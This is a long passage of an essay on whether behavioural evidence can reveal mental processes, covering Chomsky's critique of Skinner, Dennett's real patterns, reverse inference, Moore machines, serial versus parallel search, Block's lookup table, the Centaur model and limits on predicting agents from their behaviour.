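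Skinner held that when someone looks at a painting and says "Dutch", subtle properties of the painting control the response. Chomsky pointed out that the person might instead have said that the painting clashed with the wallpaper, or was hanging too low, or "Remember our camping trip last summer?" Skinner could only reply that some other property controlled each of these responses. Nobody could identify that property until the person spoke, so Skinner's account could not predict the response.

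Chomsky found a similar fault in "reinforcement". In the laboratory, this is a pellet of food, which the experimenter can identify before the rat does anything. In Skinner's book, an author's readers may reinforce him centuries later, and people reinforce themselves by talking to themselves. Chomsky concluded that "X is reinforced by Y" had become another way of saying that X wants or likes Y, so Skinner was still referring to inner states under a different name.

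Skinner's measure of behaviour was supposed to make inner states unnecessary, but it didn't transfer well from pigeons to speech. He could count a pigeon's pecks, whereas he had to judge the strength of a spoken response from several signs, including speed, energy and repetition. Chomsky replied that, by this standard, someone who wanted to impress the owner of a painting should shriek "Beautiful!" at once, repeatedly, in a loud and high-pitched voice, when looking at it in silence and then murmuring the word might work just as well.

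None of this shows that any particular inner state exists. Chomsky's objection applies equally to a psychologist who calls someone "reputation-consulting" because of how they answered a question, then cites reputation-consulting to explain the answer. Anyone who proposes a cause, inside or outside the head, needs a way to identify it other than by the response it is meant to explain.

### Rats that learned without showing it

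Chomsky also cited experiments on latent learning, which is learning that an animal does not show at the time. In the most famous one, published in 1930, Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik put hungry rats in a maze once a day. One group found food at the end every day and made fewer and fewer wrong turns. A second group never found food and improved only a little. A third group found food only from the eleventh day onwards. According to Macmillan's *Latent learning of a maze*, a textbook chart of the results, the third group did as well on day 12 as the rats that had always been fed, and continued to do so. If rats learned a maze only when they were fed for finishing it, the third group would have just begun to improve on day 12, at about the pace of the first group's early days.

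Ormrod (2008) concludes that the third group must have been learning as much as the first during those ten days. Tolman proposed that reward affects whether an animal uses what it has learned, rather than whether it learns.

So for ten days, anybody who judged the rats' learning by their performance would have been wrong. Psychologists needed the distinction between learning and "merely performance" to explain this result. That is awkward for Skinner, who defined learning as a change in the probability of a response and thought psychologists used the distinction to avoid the data.

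However, Tolman and Honzik discovered the hidden learning by changing the conditions and watching the rats again, which is what Skinner recommended. A follower of Skinner's could predict the results of day 12 from ten days of wandering plus the arrival of food, without mentioning anything in the rat's head. The experiment is much stronger evidence against the idea that learning requires reward than against the idea that psychology can manage without inner states. To challenge the second idea, the rats would have to do something that their past movements don't explain, such as taking a shortcut they have never used.

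Some theorists tried to save even the first idea. They held that animals learn by relieving a need such as hunger, and suggested that the unfed rats had been relieving a need to explore. Chomsky objected that such a claim is empty if the only evidence for the need is that the animal learned.

Tolman may not have seen himself as breaking with behaviourism, though psychologists often remember him that way. Delmore (2025), in *Re-Charting Tolman's Cognitive Maps*, argues that reading Tolman's famous article on cognitive maps in light of later psychology badly distorts its meaning. *Ambivalent Tolman* similarly treats his early talk of purposes and expectations as a remedy for problems within behaviourism, but grants that his ambiguous wording helped invite the later interpretation.

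### Beliefs as real patterns

The philosopher Daniel Dennett doubted that any measurement of the brain would make talk of beliefs and desires obsolete. People routinely predict each other by asking what someone believes and wants, and what it would make sense for them to do as a result. Dennett called this taking the intentional stance. It relies on charity, the rule of interpreting people as mostly coherent and reasonable. In *Real Patterns* (1991), he argued that the stance works because beliefs and desires are real patterns that can be seen in what people do.

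Dennett's test for a real pattern comes from data compression. A pattern exists in some data if there is a description of the data that is shorter than listing it item by item, whether or not anyone can think of that description. For example, a grid of 900 dots, each black or white, in ten rows of ninety, takes 900 bits to send dot by dot. If every row consists of ten black dots, then ten white, and so on, you can send that rule instead. If nine dots break the rule, you can add a list of exceptions. Ten bits are enough to pick out any one of 900 dots, so the exceptions take 90 bits, and the whole message is still far shorter than 900 bits.

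The saving shrinks as the noise increases. If a quarter of the dots are wrong, listing the 225 errors at ten bits each would take more bits than sending the whole picture, but a more efficient code could get the picture down to about 730 bits, and you can still see the stripes. If half the dots are wrong, no code will save anything on average, and the stripes have disappeared, even though the same program printed the picture. A pattern can therefore be real even if it has many exceptions, as most generalisations about what people believe and want do.

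In Dennett's next example, nothing is hidden. The Game of Life is a grid of square cells, each either on or off. At every tick, a cell with exactly three neighbours on comes on or stays on, a cell with exactly two stays as it is, and every other cell goes off. These rules determine everything that happens on the grid. Yet mathematicians have proved that one could build a working computer out of clusters of cells that travel across the grid and collide, and a computer can play chess. Dennett quotes an estimate of about ten trillion cells for a machine of this kind. If each cell were a millimetre wide, the screen would be three kilometres across. Somebody who knew the state of every cell could work out the machine's next move by applying the rules to trillions of cells, tick after tick, but it would be easier to recognise that the machine was playing chess and look for a good move.

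Here people already have perfect access to the inside, but that access does not replace the description in terms of moves and aims. Dennett thought the same would probably be true of brains. You can predict that a man will duck if you throw a brick at him, but you could never do so by tracing the light from the brick to his eyes and the signals from there to his muscles. The philosopher Paul Churchland expected neuroscientists to find a pattern so much better than talk of beliefs that everyone would switch to it, at least outside everyday life. Dennett conceded that this might happen, but offered to discuss the odds with anyone who expected it.

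Dennett also accepted that there might be no deeper fact about which of two conflicting accounts describes a person's real beliefs, a consequence that few users of psychological tests would welcome. Suppose that two observers, Brown and Jones, each have a compact and reliable account of what a woman, Ella, believes and wants. The accounts mostly agree, but Brown's implies that she will decide to kill herself and Jones's implies that she won't. If she does, Brown was right that time, but Jones may have been right on other occasions when Brown was wrong, and both always expected some misses. Jerry Fodor, who held that beliefs are structures in the brain, could say that at most one of the accounts describes Ella's real beliefs.

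### Whether a pattern can be a cause

Many people want to know what someone believes because they think beliefs explain actions. But a pattern in behaviour need not cause anything. Dennett himself compared beliefs to centres of gravity, which are useful in calculations but do not push or pull. If "she thinks it is raining" only summarises her behaviour, it seems her belief can't be the reason she picks up an umbrella.

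Dennett replied that critics who reason like this have too narrow an idea of causation. A "Free Lunch" sign in a restaurant window, for example, will more reliably convince passers-by in New York than in Tokyo that lunch is free, and so will draw more people in. Changing the typeface will affect the size of the crowd less than changing what passers-by take the sign to mean. An experimenter could test this by varying the sign. Dennett held that anyone who has found a predictive pattern of this sort has found a causal power.

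His example is more convincing than the general claim. A falling barometer predicts a storm, and anyone recording both could save space by using the connection, so the pattern is real by the compression test. But forcing the needle down will not bring rain. The restaurant sign is a good example because someone can change it and see what happens, and a compact description does not guarantee that.

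The philosopher of science James McAllister has also asked how we could tell which of the many patterns in a set of data are evidence of a real phenomenon. *Really Real Patterns* (2022) finds it unclear how far Dennett's account commits him to the reality of beliefs, and proposes a different test, based on how hard it is to interpret a physical system faithfully as having the pattern. If the pattern is well established in the system, a short program should be able to interpret it that way.

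Even if Dennett is right about beliefs, his argument doesn't extend to cognitive functions, because different processes can produce similar patterns, as his own example shows. He made another set of striped pictures by scattering dots around five centres, then sharpening the edges by repeatedly recolouring small groups of neighbouring dots to match the majority in each group. These looked much like the original pictures, whose program printed hard edges and then added noise. Close inspection could distinguish the two sets, but Dennett thought it could be rational to ignore the difference and describe them all as stripes.

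That is sensible for someone who wants to predict the next dot, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know how the program made the picture. "Ella wants to talk about football on Mondays" may well be true because of a pattern in her behaviour. But "This walker thought of their friends before ticking the box" describes a step that either happened or did not, and a compact summary of the ticks cannot make it true.

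### Why brain data need behaviour

Krakauer, Ghazanfar and colleagues warn in *Neuroscience Needs Behavior* (2017) that neural data alone will not reveal such a step. Different circuits can produce the same behaviour, and one circuit can produce different behaviours. Biologists have identified every cell and connection in the nervous system of the roundworm *C. elegans*, but Krakauer and colleagues describe the understanding of how this structure produces the worm's behaviour as still "frustratingly incomplete".

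Krakauer and colleagues draw on the vision scientist David Marr, who distinguished the problem a system solves, the procedure it uses, and the physical parts that carry it out. For a bird, the problem is flying, the procedure is flapping its wings, and the parts include feathers. Marr thought that trying to understand perception by studying only neurons was like trying to understand flight by studying only feathers. He thought it was much easier to work out the procedure from the problem than from the parts.

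Krakauer and colleagues use mirror neurons to illustrate the danger of mistaking an interpretation for a result. These cells in a monkey's brain fire both when the monkey performs an action and when it watches another individual perform it. Some researchers took the firing to mean that the monkey understands what the other individual intends. Krakauer and colleagues object that nobody ran an independent behavioural test of whether the monkey understood anything.

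Work on young zebrafish went better because it started with behaviour. Researchers watching the fish swim freely found that their eyes turn inwards when, and only when, they detect prey. They could then hold a fish still, show it artificial prey on a screen, and tell from its eyes whether it took the image for prey. Anyone recording from its neurons would also know when to look for the activity involved in detecting prey.

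In *The primacy of behavioral research for understanding the brain*, Niv (2021) argues that behaviour is often more useful than neural measurements for finding out what the brain does. She adds that we can also learn more about how the brain does it from a well-designed behavioural experiment than from many difficult and expensive neural studies.

These researchers all think neural data have some value. Krakauer and colleagues want careful behavioural work to come first in most cases, with each kind of research then informing the other, and they want to test causal claims by intervening on neurons. Someone who defends behavioural measures as placeholders could accept all of this, and would only have to give up the hope that a good enough scan would reveal a process to people who had not already studied the behaviour.

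### Reasoning backwards from a brain scan

Neuroscientists use the term "reverse inference" for concluding from activity in a part of the brain that a person was using a particular mental process. In 2006 the psychologist Russell Poldrack calculated how strong one such inference was. He used a database of brain-imaging experiments to count how often Broca's area, a region in the left frontal lobe that researchers have long associated with language, was active.

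| | Region active | Region not active | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons involving language | 166 | 703 | 869 |
| Other comparisons | 199 | 2,154 | 2,353 |

The region was active in 166 out of 869 comparisons involving language, or 19.1 per cent, and in 199 out of 2,353 others, or 8.5 per cent. Activity was therefore about 2.3 times as likely when language was involved. Suppose that, before seeing the scan, you thought it equally likely that the person was or wasn't using language. By Bayes' rule, the probability after seeing activity in Broca's area is:

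0.191 / (0.191 + 0.085) = 0.69

Going from 50 per cent to 69 per cent is a modest improvement, and the result depends on starting at 50. Only 27 per cent of the comparisons in the database involved language. Starting from 27 per cent instead, the probability that a comparison involved language, given that Broca's area was active, is 166 out of 365, or 45 per cent.

In the earlier example of the walkers, each answer changed the odds by a factor of 4/3. Activity in Broca's area changes them by a factor of about 2.3, so it is stronger evidence of the same kind. Activity in a more selective region would be stronger still. To raise the probability from 50 per cent to 95 per cent, activity would have to be 19 times as likely when the process was present as when it was absent. Combining many regions can also help, for the same reason that a long questionnaire is better than a single question. Poldrack's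 figures concern one region and one very broad category, so they do not show how much researchers could learn from imaging in general.

Researchers also had to label the rows. They classified a comparison as involving language by what they had asked people to do, not by looking at the brain.

### A processor with nothing hidden

The trouble may be that scans are blurred, and a complete record of every cell might be enough. In 2017 Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tested this idea on the MOS 6502, a microprocessor used in early home computers and games consoles. They simulated all 3,510 of its transistors, so they could record everything that happened in it, which nobody can do with a human brain. Jonas and Kording had the processor run three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, and treated these as its behaviours. They then analysed the processor with standard neuroscience methods.

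Neuroscientists often learn what a part of the brain does by seeing what goes wrong when it is damaged, so Jonas and Kording disabled the transistors one at a time. In a little under half of cases it made no difference, and in about as many, none of the games would run. The remaining transistors were necessary for some games and not others, because each contributes to a simple operation that only some games need. None is specifically for *Donkey Kong*, even if that game won't run without it. Jonas and Kording also found transistors whose activity was correlated with the brightness of the screen, though these had no direct role in controlling it.

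People designed the processor, so engineers already knew its operations and can draw them as a flow chart. Krakauer and colleagues stress that the neuroscientific methods failed to explain how it worked.

Processors and brains differ, so methods that fail on a processor might still succeed on a brain. Jonas and Kording also treated each game as a single behaviour. They would probably have got further if they had first worked out that the games require the processor to add, compare and store numbers, and then looked for those operations.

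Still, they had a record of every physical event in the processor, and they could not tell from it what the processor was doing. Observing it add two numbers also requires a rule for which electrical states stand for which numbers. Finding that rule is another coordination problem, and investigators who get inside a brain will face one too. But the processor really does add, and engineers can establish this by tracing its circuits, whichever game it is running. The failure of these methods is therefore no reason to think there was nothing to find except patterns in the games.

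### What "until" can mean

On this view, behavioural measures are more than a placeholder until somebody can measure the process directly, because researchers need them to develop the direct measure. Suppose neuroscientists want to find a brain signal that shows when someone is considering their reputation. They have to compare people who are doing so with people who are not, and at the start they can only identify the two groups by behaviour. If they sort people by their answers to a questionnaire, the signal will reproduce the questionnaire's mistakes, and may track a tendency to agree with statements instead.

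This would be viciously circular if the researchers blamed the scanner whenever it disagreed with the questionnaire, because they could never learn anything from the scanner. But they could calibrate the signal on a different task, by asking people to judge some activities by their own feelings and others by what their friends would say. Then they could look for the signal in the two walkers and others like them, whose questionnaire answers had played no part in the calibration.

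Suppose the signal divides these people into two groups that give the same answers. The researchers then tell everyone that their friends have changed their minds about them. If the people with the signal tend to change their answers and the others don't, the scanner has detected a difference that the questionnaire missed. The researchers would then have good reason to trust the scanner over the questionnaire when the two disagree, much as people came to trust thermometers over touch. The neural measure would not be circular, even though it depended on behaviour at the start.

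People who think of their friends because a researcher told them to may not be doing what the second walker does out of habit. The signal might appear when people follow the instruction but not when they think of their friends habitually. Only further experiments could settle that, and they would probably involve more behaviour.

Physicists could eventually check thermometers without asking how hot anything felt, but neuroscientists can't fully check neural measures without looking at behaviour. They can make some checks without it, such as whether two recording methods agree. But as with Regnault's air thermometers, agreement shows only that the measures are reliable. To show that their signal reflects a person consulting their reputation, and not mental effort or boredom, neuroscientists would still need to connect it with what people do.

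A neural measure could therefore outweigh a question about walks, a whole questionnaire, or even someone's sincere account of their own thinking, but it is much harder to see how it could outweigh all the behavioural evidence at once. If the scanner indicated that a woman was consulting her reputation, but nothing she learned about her friends' opinions affected her answers under any conditions anyone could devise, it would be more reasonable to doubt the scanner.

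## The objection that different processes can produce the same behaviour

The sceptic claims that some pairs of mental processes give the same probability to every result of every possible behavioural experiment. If so, a longer questionnaire would not help to tell them apart, because even a complete record of someone's behaviour under every condition would fit both processes equally well.

The objection applies to only some facts about how a mind works internally. Everyone accepts that behaviour rules out a great many processes. For example, a child who writes that 52 − 38 = 14 did not subtract the smaller digit from the larger in each column, which would have given 26. People disagree about how many processes remain possible and whether the differences between them matter.

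### Two boxes with a lamp

The mathematician Edward Moore gave the problem an exact form in 1956, in *Gedanken-Experiments on Sequential Machines*. Each of Moore's machines is always in one of a fixed number of internal states. Its output depends on its state, and each input moves it to another state according to a rule. The experimenter can supply inputs and watch outputs, but can't look inside the machine.

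Two imaginary boxes each have one button and one lamp. The first has two states, A and B, and each press switches it from one to the other. The second has four states and counts presses from 0 to 3 before starting again at 0. Its lamp is on at 1 and 3.

| Presses so far | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State of first box | A | B | A | B | A | B |
| State of second box | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
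| Lamp on either box | off | on | off | on | off | on |

Every press switches the second box's number between even and odd, including the press that takes it from 3 to 0, so the two lamps will always match. But the boxes differ inside, because only the second keeps track of whether the number of presses is a multiple of four.

Moore also proved that any finite experiment leaves some machines that only a longer one could rule out. A third box might behave like the first for a thousand presses and then stay dark for ever, and nobody who stopped before then would know. But if you know that a box with one button has at most ten states, nineteen presses are enough to work out everything its lamp will ever do, though not whether it has two states or four.

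Simplicity is a good reason to choose a design when building a lamp that behaves this way, but it is a poorer guide to what is inside a box that already exists. The maker may have used a four-state counter because some were left over. Brains evolved through changes to older brains, so they may well contain parts that a designer would have left out.

Moore's experimenter sees only the lamp. Psychologists can also measure how long people take and what mistakes they make, which ought to help.

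### Searching memory one item at a time or all at once

The best-known attempt to infer a mental process from response times is the psychologist Saul Sternberg's *High-Speed Scanning in Human Memory* (1966). Sternberg asked people to memorise one to six digits, then showed them a test digit and timed how long they took to indicate whether it was in the list. The average time rose in a nearly straight line, by about 38 milliseconds for each extra digit. He concluded that people compare the test digit with the memorised ones serially (one after another), at 25 to 30 a second.

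Sternberg also concluded that people keep checking after they find a match. *Effect of a Simple Experimental Control* (Corbin and Marquer, 2023) explains that this inference rests on "yes" and "no" answers slowing down at the same rate as the list gets longer. If people stopped at a match, they would check only about half the list before saying "yes", and each extra digit would add about 19 milliseconds to a "yes" answer instead of 38.

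Now suppose each comparison takes a random time, exponentially distributed with a mean of 38 milliseconds. An exponential process has no memory, so however long a comparison has been running, the expected time remaining is still 38 milliseconds. Four comparisons in a row take 4 × 38 = 152 milliseconds on average.

A different mind might run all four comparisons in parallel, dividing a fixed capacity equally among those it hasn't finished. With a quarter of the capacity, each comparison would take 152 milliseconds on average. But the first to finish would take less time. When several exponential processes run side by side, the average wait for the first to finish is the average time for one of them divided by the number running, which here is 152/4, or 38 milliseconds. The three remaining comparisons then get a third of the capacity each, and so on.

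| Comparisons unfinished | Share of capacity for each | Mean time for each at that share (ms) | Mean wait until one finishes (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1/4 | 152 | 38 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 114 | 38 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 76 | 38 |
| 1 | all | 38 | 38 |

The waits add up to 152 milliseconds, as before. More than the averages match, because in both minds the total is the sum of four independent exponential waits with the same mean. The probability density of finishing at time t, in milliseconds, is therefore the same for both:

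f(t) = t³ e^(−t/38) / (6 × 38⁴)

The two processes would produce the same histogram even with a million response times. If the serial mind checks the digits in random order, the probability that a given digit finishes first, second, third or last is also the same in both minds.

James Townsend's *Serial vs. Parallel Processing* (1990) describes how psychologists discovered this. Several researchers proposed parallel models that could produce Sternberg's straight line, starting with Richard Atkinson and colleagues in 1969. Townsend then showed in 1971 and 1972 that serial and parallel models could each reproduce the effect of list length that the other predicted, and he and Dirk Vorberg later proved more general theorems.

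Sternberg had refuted one important kind of parallel process, in which capacity is unlimited and each comparison takes 38 milliseconds on average however many are running. The slowest of four would then take 38 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4), or about 79 milliseconds, and each extra digit would add less time than the one before, producing a curve that flattens out. Sternberg found a straight line instead. According to Townsend, a straight line shows primarily that capacity is limited.

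A flat line would have been more informative, because a serial mind could produce one only by speeding up each comparison in exact proportion to the number of digits, and few people would believe that it does this.

Townsend complained that researchers went on treating a rising line as a sign of serial processing. Some acknowledged the problem but chose the serial account as the simpler one, and in later work "as if serial" tended to become "serial". Two decades later, *Experimental Discrimination of the World's Simplest and Most Antipodal Models* (Townsend, Yang and Burns, 2011) still called the two kinds of model "shockingly hard to tell apart". Emory University's teaching page *Scanning Short-Term Memory* says that people clearly search serially to the end of the list, and reports that Sternberg reached the same conclusion in a 2016 review. Sternberg may be right, but the straight line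 alone can't show that the search is serial.

### Pictures or descriptions

The serial and parallel models differ in the order of events. In 1978 the psychologist John Anderson argued that a similar problem arises in inferring the form in which the mind stores information.

Psychologists were then arguing about mental images. In 1971 Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler had shown people pairs of drawings of solid shapes and asked whether the shapes were the same. The further one shape was turned from the other, the longer people took, as if they were rotating a picture in their heads. Zenon Pylyshyn and others thought the mind stores something more like a description.

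Anderson pointed out in *Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery* that behaviour depends both on the form of what is stored and on what the mind does with it. Any theory about pictures can therefore have a twin about descriptions. If c is a code that turns each picture into a list of coordinates, and p is a process such as rotating a picture, the twin stores the list and applies:

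p′ = c ∘ p ∘ c⁻¹

The twin decodes the list into a picture, rotates the picture, and encodes the result as a list. As long as different pictures have different lists, the twin always gives the same answers as the original. Anderson concluded that, without decisive physiological evidence, nobody could establish whether the mind uses pictures or lists. His conclusion is close to the placeholder argument's second premise, but it does not support using behaviour in the meantime.

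Frederick Hayes-Roth and Pylyshyn each published a reply in 1979, and Anderson answered them in the same volume without giving up his conclusion. Between them, the critics raised two main objections. The twin has extra work to do, so it may give the same answers but take a different amount of time. It is also a poor explanation, because the only way to construct it is to copy an existing theory.

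The objection about time is strong if the twin really decodes and encodes at every step. But a mind could rotate a list of coordinates directly, recalculating every point one degree at a time, and it would then take twice as long to rotate 120 degrees as 60. Nothing about lists requires such small steps, so the theory assumes them only to fit the data. But nothing about mental pictures requires them either, because a mental picture isn't a solid object like a cardboard shape, which has to pass through every angle as it turns.

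So Anderson seems to have been right that psychologists can't test the form of storage by itself. They can test a particular form combined with a particular process, and that combination can fail the test. How much this limitation matters depends on how freely a theorist may adjust the process after seeing the results.

### Breaking a tie

Two theories that explain one experiment equally well may predict different results in another. Townsend stresses that when a serial model mimics a parallel one, only their equations for a particular experiment match, and that a machine made of wires, gears or neurons still works either serially or in parallel. He describes several experiments that could reveal which.

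In one of them, every item on a screen is a target, so people can respond as soon as any comparison finishes. A serial searcher should take 38 milliseconds whether there is one target or four, because the first item checked is always a match. With unlimited capacity, four comparisons run at once at full speed, and the first finishes in 38/4, or 9.5 milliseconds. Townsend thought such experiments on visual displays had mostly favoured parallel processing. But a parallel searcher with a fixed capacity would also take 38 milliseconds with four targets, because each comparison would run at a quarter of full speed. Faster responses with more targets would therefore be evidence against both the serial and the fixed-capacity searcher, while equally fast responses would not distinguish between those two.

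A more powerful test keeps the number of items the same and varies the difficulty of each one separately. Sternberg introduced the idea for serial processes in 1969. Townsend extended it to parallel ones, and he and Georgie Nozawa published the fullest version in 1995. Suppose someone must finish two comparisons, one for each item, before answering, and each takes 40 milliseconds if it is easy and 60 if it is hard. In a serial search the two times add up, while a simple parallel search takes as long as the slower comparison.

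| | Both easy (ms) | One hard (ms) | Both hard (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serial | 80 | 100 | 120 |
| Parallel | 40 | 60 | 60 |

In the serial search, making an item harder adds 20 milliseconds whether or not the other item is hard. In the parallel search, making the first item harder adds 20 milliseconds, but making the second harder as well adds nothing, because the person is already waiting for the first. Subtracting the time added by the first hard item from the time added by the second gives the interaction contrast, which is 20 − 20 = 0 for the serial search and 0 − 20 = −20 for the parallel one. Real comparison times vary, but the contrast remains zero for serial search and negative for parallel search as long as the two parallel comparisons are independent. Townsend and Nozawa apply this calculation to the whole distribution of response times. Serial processing produces a curve that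 falls below zero and then rises above it by an equal area, and parallel processing produces one that stays below zero.

A parallel process could imitate Sternberg's line by slowing down as the list gets longer, but it can't do that here because the number of items never changes. The method still can't distinguish the fixed-capacity mind from the serial one, because both have a contrast of zero. The fixed-capacity mind always uses its full capacity, so two comparisons that need 40 and 60 milliseconds of full effort take 100 milliseconds together, however it divides its effort between them. The method assumes that making one item harder affects only the work on that item. That assumption fails here because a harder item takes up its share of the capacity for longer, which delays the other item.

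Researchers in Belgrade have applied the method to memory search. Five people memorised two nonsense words at a time and judged whether a test word was one of them. The researchers made some comparisons harder by choosing words that sounded alike. One person's contrasts were clearly negative, at −37 and −43 milliseconds, which is evidence of parallel search. Another's results looked serial throughout. The other three people's results looked serial when the test word came 0.7 seconds after the list, though less clearly for one of them, and parallel when it came after 2 seconds. Averaging all five people's results would have led the researchers to conclude that people search serially. Five people are too few to show how common each pattern is, but there may be no single way that people search memory.

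An experimenter could try to tell the serial mind from the fixed-capacity one by interrupting them. Halfway through a list of four letters, the serial mind has finished some comparisons, has at most one partly done and hasn't started the rest. The fixed-capacity mind shares its capacity among the letters and may have several comparisons partly done, so it should more often confuse several letters with similar ones, such as E with F, on the same trial. Townsend suggests looking for such confusions, but admits that they couldn't rule out a hybrid, in which a single process switches between the letters and does a little work on each.

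All of these tests rely on assumptions, so Townsend recommends using several. A theorist can usually adjust a model to fit response times alone. Fitting response times, errors and the effects of interruption with the same settings is harder, and harder still if other researchers have already fixed those settings in a different task. Evidence from the brain can constrain a model in the same way, even if it shows only part of the process.

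### A table with every answer in it

Knowing everything a person would say might not be enough to know whether they were thinking. The philosopher Ned Block argued this in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), with a thought experiment about a machine that holds an hour-long typed conversation.

A person can type only so much in an hour, so the number of possible hour-long conversations is finite. Suppose that a team writes down every one in which the machine's side is sensible, and stores them in the machine. When you type a sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that starts with it and prints the second line. When you reply, it finds one that starts with the three lines so far and prints the fourth. It converses as sensibly as the team could, but only by looking things up. Block thought the machine had about as much intelligence as a toaster, and that any intelligence in its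 replies belonged to the people who wrote them.

Nobody could build Block's machine. If you had only a thousand sensible things to type at each of thirty turns, its table would have to cover 1,000³⁰, or 10⁹⁰, conversations, and the observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Block knew this, but he was arguing about what intelligence is, so he needed only a coherent case of intelligent behaviour without intelligence.

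The table is much less convincing as an argument about what is in people's heads. A brain has fewer than a hundred billion neurons, so someone who talks sensibly for an hour, on topics the listener chooses, is not consulting a complete table of conversations. As with Moore's boxes, we can infer much more from behaviour when we know something about the size of what produced it.

Small tables are common, however. An adult who says that 7 × 8 is 56 has usually remembered it, while a child may have added up eight sevens. Konigsberg (2026), in *Beyond Behavior*, concludes from Block's argument that no behavioural test can distinguish a system that reasons from one that has memorised a table. That is right if the table can be any size. But hardly anyone has memorised 17 × 23, so a teacher who wants to know whether a pupil can multiply should ask a question like that.

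Konigsberg also argues that we have better grounds for inferring inner states in people than in machines, because we know that other people have nervous systems, bodies and childhoods like our own. This similarity is a good reason to believe someone who says they are in pain, but it helps less with the walkers, since people with ordinary bodies and childhoods can either consult their feelings or think of what their friends say.

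### Centaur

In 2025 psychologists began arguing about a real system that predicts human choices well but may not use the same processes as people. Marcel Binz, Eric Schulz and colleagues described the system, Centaur, in *Nature*. They took Llama 3.1, a language model made by Meta, and trained it further on transcripts of 160 psychology experiments containing more than ten million choices. Centaur predicts what someone will do next in an experiment from a record of what they have done so far. In nearly all the experiments, it predicted the choices of people it had not been trained on better than psychologists' specialised models did. Its predictions also stayed accurate after some changes to the experiments, such as a new cover story. Binz and colleagues presented it as a step towards a unified theory of cognition.

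In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) accuse Binz and colleagues of an "ascription fallacy", treating human-level performance as evidence of human-like mechanisms. Centaur was trained to match human choices, so its success at this is unsurprising, and many different mechanisms could produce it. Binz and colleagues also found that Centaur's internal activity became more similar to human brain activity after training. Da Pelo and colleagues reply that this is only a correlation, which could arise because the model and the people were doing the same tasks.

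They then tried to get similar results without Centaur's training. They used the two-step task, in which people make two choices in a row to win a reward. Researchers use it to study how people learn from rewards. Other language models, which had no special training on the task but could look up information about its structure, came close to Centaur's accuracy, and some of the differences were not statistically significant. Models without the extra training also matched brain scans about as well as Centaur did.

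This suggests that a system can match people on this task fairly easily, so a match is weak evidence about how the system works. It does not prove that Centaur works differently from people.

In *Modern Alchemy*, Guest, Scharfenberg and van Rooij more broadly criticise researchers who infer shared mechanisms from correlations. They compare this to the long European effort to copy Chinese porcelain. One result was bone china, which is white, thin and translucent like porcelain but contains ash from cattle bones. The potters had succeeded, because they wanted a substance with the right properties. But a psychologist who says that the mind carries out a particular computation is making a claim about how behaviour is produced, and similar behaviour from another system is much weaker evidence for that.

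Behaviour has also provided evidence against Centaur. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues reported that it could recall up to 256 digits in a test of short-term memory, where people usually manage about seven. Centaur therefore lacks whatever limits human memory in that test. Like asking for 17 × 23, the test goes beyond the range in which two different systems happen to agree.

Centaur can be useful to psychologists if its predictions are accurate, even if its critics are right that it doesn't work like a person. If it predicts choices that a simple theory of decision-making gets wrong, those choices contain a pattern that the theory doesn't account for. Binz and colleagues used Centaur in this way to improve a simple model of how people use expert ratings to choose between two products.

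### How far behaviour narrows the possibilities

Even when behaviour can't identify what is going on inside a mind, it may narrow down the possibilities, and sometimes one can calculate by how much. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, do this for an agent's beliefs about cause and effect. Their paper is about AI systems, but its mathematics applies to any agent that meets its assumptions. They assume that the agent picks whatever it expects to work best, which is a large assumption about people, and that it knows how well each option works in familiar conditions. An observer sees the agent's choices and their results, and wants to predict what it will do when conditions change.

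In their example, an AI system chooses between two treatments, A and B. Out of every five patients, two naturally have blood pressure at a certain level. Both of them recover on B, but only one recovers on A. Of the other three, one recovers whichever treatment is given. Overall, 40 per cent recover on A and 60 per cent on B, so the system chooses B. Now suppose that every patient takes a second drug, which fixes their blood pressure at that level. The table shows two sets of beliefs the system might hold.

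| | A, normally | B, normally | A, with second drug | B, with second drug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery rate under first set of beliefs | 40% | 60% | 20% | 80% |
| Recovery rate under second set of beliefs | 40% | 60% | 80% | 40% |

Both sets of beliefs fit everything the observer has seen, including which recoveries go with which blood pressure. But a system with the first set would keep choosing B, and one with the second would switch to A.

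The observer can still put limits on what the system believes. The second drug changes nothing for the 40 per cent of patients who already had that blood pressure, and all of them recover on B and half of them on A. Any number of the other 60 per cent might recover on A or on B. The system must therefore believe that, with the second drug, between 40 and 100 per cent of all patients would recover on B, and between 20 and 80 per cent on A. The advantage of B over A lies between −40 percentage points (40 − 80) and +80 (100 − 20). With no evidence, the range would have been −100 to +100.

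That range includes zero, so the observer can't predict the choice. Things would be different if more patients already had the right blood pressure. Let p be the proportion who do, and suppose that the same recovery rates hold among them. In the worst case for B, everyone else would recover on A and nobody else on B, so the observer can be sure that the system will choose B only if:

p × (1 − 0.5) > 1 − p

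This is true when p is more than two-thirds. We can learn more from the old behaviour when the new conditions are closer to the old ones.

Weaker assumptions widen the range. When Bellot and colleagues allow the system's beliefs about familiar conditions to be slightly wrong, the range grows to between −55 and +88 percentage points. If the observer knows that something about blood pressure will change but not what, past behaviour gives no information about the choice. Watching the system in more than one environment narrows the range.

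Bellot and colleagues prove that behaviour can't show whether the system thinks a patient would have done just as well if they had belonged to a different group, such as another sex or race. The evidence fits a belief that group makes no difference as well as it fits a belief in a large difference. Beliefs about harm are easier to infer. Since 60 per cent of patients recover on B and only 40 per cent on A, a system that knows these figures must believe that at least 20 per cent would recover on B but not on A. Giving A to everyone would leave those patients worse off. The observer can work this out because the system tries both treatments in similar patients, whereas nobody assigns patients to a sex or a race.

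In these results, Bellot and colleagues use a set of beliefs to represent whatever guides the system's choices, and make no claim about how the system works inside. Even if behaviour determined every one of those beliefs, an observer would know what the system was going to do, but not whether it compared the treatments one after the other or both at once.

### Questions that behaviour can settle

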